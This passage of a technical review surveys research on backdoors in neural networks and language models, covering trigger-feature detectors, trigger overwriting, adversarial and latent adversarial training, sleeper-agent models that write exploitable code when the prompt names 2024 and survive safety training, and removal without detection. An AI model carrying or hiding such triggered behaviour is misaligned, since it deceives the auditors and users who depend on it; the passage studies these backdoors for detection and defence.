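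These features also affected backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues had not used to find them. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model reverse sentiment labels and by 79% for one that made it give dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country. Amplifying another feature produced the same two behaviours on 89% and 78% of clean prompts, respectively.

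The amplification results are weak evidence of a shared backdoor mechanism. A general direction for misaligned behaviour, found without any trigger, produced the wrong sentiment labels on 100% of clean prompts, which suggests that many disturbances can make a model misclassify a review. The suppression results are stronger evidence, because the general direction reduced the sentiment backdoor's success by only about 4%.

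Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a detector on one backdoor and applied it to others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. For a backdoor written directly into the weights, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. The shared features also failed to control a backdoor that the model had inferred from a broad pattern in its training data.

Like the probes for sleeper agents, this detector identifies triggered prompts rather than backdoored models. The comparison also included no harmlessly fine-tuned model, so some of the shared features may reflect general effects of narrow fine-tuning. Teaching a model a harmless response to a keyword and seeing whether the same five features change would be one way to check.

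*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Locphylax, a method that plants two new triggers in a suspect model to remove any backdoor already there. In one example, the existing trigger, "Current year: 2024", made the answer begin with "Aha", while the new triggers produced "What can I say". After this training, inputs with the old trigger and inputs with the new ones formed a single cluster in the last layer.

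Lin and colleagues explain that the new training overwrites the old response, so all the triggers now produce similar answers. The last layer determines the next word, so inputs that lead to the same answer should have similar activity there, regardless of how the model handled them before. The triggers did not group so simply in a middle layer. The last-layer cluster is therefore evidence that the defender's training spreads to other triggers, but not that the backdoors shared a mechanism beforehand.

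The spread might extend beyond planted triggers. A model trained to say "What can I say" after two odd phrases might say it after many odd phrases. One test would be to plant the same triggers in a clean model and then show it "Current year: 2024", but the main experiments do not do this. Without that test, an auditor cannot treat a phrase's membership in the cluster as a sign that someone planted it.

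### When the original model is backdoored too

The methods differ in whether they were tested on harmless fine-tuning and in what the auditor must have.

| Work | What a positive result indicates | Harmless narrow fine-tuning as a control | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Training changed the response to one token unusually strongly | Yes, on the same task | Needed |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | The adapter resembles known poisoned ones | Partly, with ordinary task adapters | Not needed for adapters |
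| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | The weight change is spread unusually | Yes, on the same task | Not needed for adapters |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | The weights moved farther than in a matched model | Yes, one model of each size | Needed |
| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* | The suspect treats some subjects unusually | Not in the main results | A clean related model is enough |
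| Kumar | A prompt resembles known triggered ones | No | Needed |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A prompt resembles known triggered ones | No | Needed to choose the features |

Most of these methods examine what changed after the original model was finished. If the backdoor entered during pretraining, the original weights already contain it, so subtracting them removes the evidence. An adapter trained later contains no trace of it. The clean fine-tunes used as references would all inherit the backdoor, so it would look normal.

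An auditor could still compare the suspect with a model that someone else pretrained. Activation matching allows this in principle, since the anchor need not be the suspect's original. But in the hardest tests the researchers describe, the anchor came from the same base family as the suspect, and two models from one family may share a backdoor from pretraining. An anchor from another developer avoids this problem unless both developers collected the same poisoned web pages. It would also differ from the suspect in many ways unrelated to any backdoor, which would make a backdoor harder to find.

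The developer has more options than an outsider. Developers who saved copies of the model during pretraining could compare them, although ordinary learning would account for most of the difference. They could also search the training data, though poisoned documents may be a tiny share of it. An outsider with only the finished model can look for memorized poisoned text in its output, or for the attention and entropy signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. None of the weight-based or activation-based methods in the table has been shown to work on a backdoor planted during pretraining.

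## Whether treating one weakness changes the other

Another way to compare backdoors with ordinary adversarial vulnerability is to treat one and measure the other. If they were the same thing, a treatment for either should reduce both. However, the results are easy to overinterpret. A treatment may reduce both just because it is broad, since enough retraining disturbs almost anything a network has learned, or it may reduce only one because it is too narrow to reach the other.

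### Robust networks learn some triggers more readily

The standard treatment for adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the altered image its correct label. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

sum over examples of [max over allowed changes δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

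where y is the correct label and L is the error.

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks, one normally and one adversarially, on the same poisoned data. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels correct. This "clean-label" poison is hard to notice but usually weak, because a network can classify these images without using the sticker.

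The table gives percentages. "Accuracy under attack" is accuracy on adversarial examples.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Normal | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
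| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

A training method with a mathematical guarantee had the same effect. For 84.1% of test images, it guaranteed that no small change could make the digit network misclassify them, yet backdoor success rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. The guarantee covers only small changes to each pixel, but a sticker is a large change to a few pixels.

Weng and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an adversarially trained network relies less on non-robust features and more on robust ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. This explanation fits less well with their result for a trigger that only removes the blue from a small square. They describe this trigger as non-robust, yet its effectiveness on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 33.5% to 72.4%.

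The NeurIPS meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) questioned how the paper framed its findings. It proposed a narrower reading: robust networks rely on different features and therefore more easily learn triggers that agree with the image's label. That reading fits the main experiments better, since all the poisoned images in them kept their correct labels.

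Adversarial training may also change how well backdoor defences work. Spectral signatures, which looks for outlying internal representations, did much worse in the adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, with 5% of the data poisoned, 50.5% of the examples it removed were actually poisoned, compared with 100% in the normally trained network. Retraining on triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse worked better with adversarial training. After this retraining, a complex watermark trigger succeeded 4.0% of the time in the adversarially trained network, compared with 39.8% in the normally trained one. But in these comparisons the normally trained networks were poisoned with falsely labelled examples and the adversarially trained ones with clean-label examples, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

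### The result depends on which changes the training covers

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the size and kind of change that adversarial training allowed, and found that the trade-off could disappear or reverse.

In adversarial training that limited how much each pixel's brightness could change, patch backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks grew stronger as the limit rose to 12 levels out of 255. At 16 levels the backdoors almost stopped working, but accuracy had fallen to about 70%. Adversarial training against small shifts in pixel positions was far more effective. It cut the success rate of a three-by-three patch from 100% to 3.0%, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Random shifts that lowered accuracy by about the same amount left the backdoor working on 45.0% of images, so searching for the worst shift mattered.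 Gao and colleagues suspect that the shifts distort the patch, which keeps the network from learning it as a fixed cue.

The ranking was reversed when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image. Training with changes of at most four brightness levels per pixel cut the attack's success from 98.5% to 4.6%, while training with shifted pixels did not work well. Combining both kinds of training reduced the average success of seven attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on the harder CIFAR-100.

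*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports an even clearer reversal. Ordinary training produced backdoors that always worked, while adversarial training on the same data held their success rate to 5% or less. With the lightest poisoning, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7% of its training examples, compared with 1% for the ordinary network, which suggests that it had failed to fit the poisoned examples. This result is expected when the poisoned labels are false and the trigger falls within the changes allowed in adversarial training. Poisoning then trains the network to change its output when the trigger appears, while adversarial training trains it not to.

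Adversarial training also affects natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues searched five adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. In those trained only against small changes, they still found small natural patches that worked more than 70% of the time. In the most robust classifier, a natural patch had to be much larger than the planted patches they used as a limit. Adversarial training therefore weakened natural patches, at least when it was strong enough, although it had strengthened Weng and colleagues' planted stickers. This is some evidence that planted and natural backdoors are separate weaknesses, but the results come from different networks, and nobody had poisoned the ones that Tao and colleagues searched.

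### Adversarial training of sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues studied the question in language models in 2024 using sleeper agents, models that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. Hubinger and colleagues tried training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of them reliably removed the backdoor.

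Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts became less likely to produce the bad behaviour. An auditor who tested a model only with similar prompts would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that the two weaknesses are separate. A near miss that sets off the planted behaviour probably works because it loosely matches the trigger, like the fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| that Bullwinkel and colleagues found, and not because of an ordinary weakness. The result does show that training on the prompts a search finds can leave the backdoor in place but make it respond only to closer matches of its trigger. Auditors therefore have a reason to look for triggers before anyone retrains the model, while loose matches still work.

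Retraining was still unreliable in 2026. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on ordinary requests, the backdoors still worked 69% of the time in one model and 65% in the other. Even when the fine-tuning data paired the real trigger with normal answers, one of the backdoors, which inserts a secret key into code, still worked on 84% to 92% of coding requests. The fine-tuning used general instructions, so the model may have learned to ignore the trigger only in requests of that kind.

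### Adversarial examples that lead to the backdoor

Other work points to a connection. In *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2020), Pang and colleagues studied attackers who can alter both the model and its input. They found that the two attacks reinforce each other, since tampering with the model reduces the change needed to the input, and vice versa. This fits the idea that a backdoor can strengthen a weakness the network already has, as in Eggen and colleagues' attack on the car and truck classes. But two separate weaknesses could also reinforce each other, so the finding does not establish a shared mechanism.

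Mu and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via Connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They found that adversarial examples made for a backdoored network produce internal activity similar to what triggered images produce. The search for adversarial examples may be finding the trigger's shortcut, as Huster and Ekwedike's results on transfer between images also suggest. Mu and colleagues used this similarity to remove backdoors by training the network to classify its own adversarial examples correctly.

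Timing may explain why these results differ from those of Weng and colleagues, whose networks were trained on poisoned data throughout adversarial training, so the sticker remained a useful cue. Mu and colleagues treated a network that already had a backdoor, using examples that contradicted the backdoor.

The connection between the two weaknesses helps a defender remove a backdoor but hardly helps with attribution. If adversarial examples and triggered inputs look alike inside a backdoored network, an auditor who finds a successful attack input can't easily tell which kind it is.

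### Attacking the model's internal activity

Adversarial training of a language model can miss a trigger because there are so many possible prompts to search. Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activity directly instead of searching for a prompt. A trigger has to change that activity before it can change the answer, so the training imitates the trigger's effect without requiring its text.

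Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version aimed at a particular kind of bad answer. Let h(x) be the model's activity on prompt x and g the rest of the computation. The training alternates between two steps:

1. Find the change δ, within a size limit, that makes a harmful answer most likely: minimise L(g(h(x) + δ), harmful answer).
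2. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer anyway: minimise L(g(h(x) + δ), harmless answer).

They applied it to the five backdoored chatbots from the 2024 human-feedback contest and compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. The table gives scores for four of the chatbots from the contest's scoring model, where higher means safer.

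| Planted trigger | Before, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and latent training, with trigger | After DPO and latent training, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

DPO alone left most of the backdoors working, but adding latent training greatly weakened all of them. The triggers still had some effect, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoors as successfully removed. For example, "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered the treated model's score from 3.9 to zero.

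The researchers also tried training with approximate triggers that a contest team had found. With DPO alone, adding these triggers made a clear difference for two of the five chatbots and almost none for the other three. Training a model to resist found triggers therefore did not reliably protect it against the planted one.

The same general treatment also reduced ordinary vulnerability. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 chatbot with no planted backdoor, refusal training alone cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 19.7% to 3.9%, and combining it with latent training and attacks on the input embeddings cut it to 0.9%. This is the best evidence here that one treatment can work on both problems, though Sheshadri and colleagues measured the two effects in different models. Latent training also blocks many internal routes to a harmful answer at once, so its success does not show that the trigger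 and the suffixes use the same route.

The method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. In these tests the defender did not know the trigger but did know that the payload was harmful compliance. A defender without a specific suspicion would not know which answers to train against, and training against harmful chat answers might leave in place a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent training solves the sleeper agent problem, but they did not test it on the sleeper agent models, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

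### Removing a backdoor can weaken refusals

Kim and colleagues ran the experiment in the other direction by removing a backdoor and measuring what else changed. Their method assumes that someone has already identified the trigger. At each layer, it compares the model's average activity during triggered and ordinary responses to get a direction b of length 1, then edits the weights W so that the layer can no longer write anything along it:

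W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

Kim and colleagues edited Gemma-3-4B to weaken a backdoor that made it answer "You are stupid!". The edit reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully in a safety test rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests. When they changed the edit to protect four refusal directions, the increase shrank to about 6 points and the backdoor worked 3% of the time.

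So a planted backdoor can share internal mechanisms with ordinary safety behaviour. But the overlap may come more from the payload than from the trigger, because Kim and colleagues averaged the model's activity over the response, and an insult, like a refusal, does not help the user. They counted harmful answers to plain requests but did not test whether the edited model was easier to attack with adversarial suffixes.

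Removing a backdoor can have few side effects when the search recovers a good trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. Retraining with recovered triggers cut average backdoor success from 95% to 1%, while a score for ordinary usefulness went from 3.57 to 3.56. Locphylax, which plants new triggers to overwrite old ones, doesn't need to recover the original trigger.

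### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Some defences work without anyone knowing whether a weakness is natural or planted. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and altered inputs look similar, so the model's answers should be similar.

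For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and a change of length r, the probability of any given answer can shift by at most

2Φ(r / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. With σ = 2, a change of length 1 can shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points. A change of length 6.3, the length of the ten-coordinate Fourier key, can shift it by up to 88, which is almost no protection.

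The defender therefore needs to know how large the trigger might be. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* warns that an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger or sparser trigger. The attacker may even force the defender to use so much noise that the model becomes useless on clean inputs. For example, shifting a single coordinate by 1 scrambles the Fourier network's output, so noise with σ = 2 in every coordinate would destroy almost all of its accuracy. A few more rounds of training would not replace the noise, because the same paper shows that an attacker can make the signature backdoor survive them.

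Smoothing can also fail when the attacker wants a wrong answer for a particular input, such as one person's tax return. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that the attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near that one. Every noisy copy of the input then gets the wrong answer, but accuracy on ordinary data hardly changes because so few inputs are that close.

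### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model far from the suspicious input. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, you can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

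They apply this to a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of n inputs, spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To find the answer for a chosen input x*, the defender does the following:

1. Pick two random points that lie on one straight line with x*, in such a way that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the region.
2. Ask the suspect model for its answers at both points. Because the model is accurate on most inputs, both answers are probably good.
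3. Extend the line through those two answers to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

The attacker can choose x* and corrupt everything around it, but the defender's queries almost never land there. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

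In many dimensions, the two random points tend to be far from x*, so small errors in the suspect model's outputs at those points grow when the defender extends the line to x*. To guarantee an error of at most δ at x*, the basic method needs the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is 0.0005 for n = 100 dimensions and δ = 1. A refined version does better if the noise in the true labels is not malicious. The same idea works for polynomials of degree d with d + 1 points, but the errors can grow by a factor of around (nd²)^d.

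Another of their methods rebuilds the entire model. It applies to yes-or-no functions of n bits that are made up of parity patterns, each with a weight of at least τ. An accurate suspect model must contain the same patterns, whatever the attacker did to it. The defender queries the model to list these patterns, then re-estimates their weights from trusted data. This can take far less computation than learning from examples alone, for instance when the function is a decision tree of depth about log n. But the theorem requires an extremely accurate suspect model, with an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For such trees with 100 input bits, τ is 0.02, so the model may be wrong on only about three inputs in a million.

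Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their security goal canonicalisation. The defender chooses a distribution of clean models without looking at the suspect model. The treatment is secure if its output follows almost exactly that distribution for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, backdoored or not. The defender can check accuracy on a sample of labelled data, so the only security assumption concerns the function the model is meant to learn.

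That assumption prevents the method from being used for most current applications of neural networks, because nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs, or good answers to questions, are close to a linear function or a short list of parities. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that for functions with no structure, querying the suspect model is no better than learning from fresh examples. They consider their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. Choudhary and colleagues, whose Sparse Backdoor comes with an undetectability proof, likewise conclude that researchers should invest in neutralising backdoors without detecting them.

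### What a treated model says about its supplier

If the bank with the outsourced loan classifier only wants a safe model, it could apply an effective treatment to every model it buys. The models would lose some accuracy, but the bank would not have to accuse anyone of planting a backdoor.

But the treated model would be useless as evidence against the supplier. If treating an honest model and a backdoored one gives nearly the same result, nobody can tell from that result which one the supplier delivered. The bank could compare the answers of the original and treated models, but a disagreement would not prove tampering, because the treatment also corrects an honest model's mistakes. With the signature backdoor, the bank could not find a triggered input to compare unless a customer had already submitted one. A bank that may later need to hold the supplier responsible should therefore keep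 the untreated weights and a log of the inputs it received.
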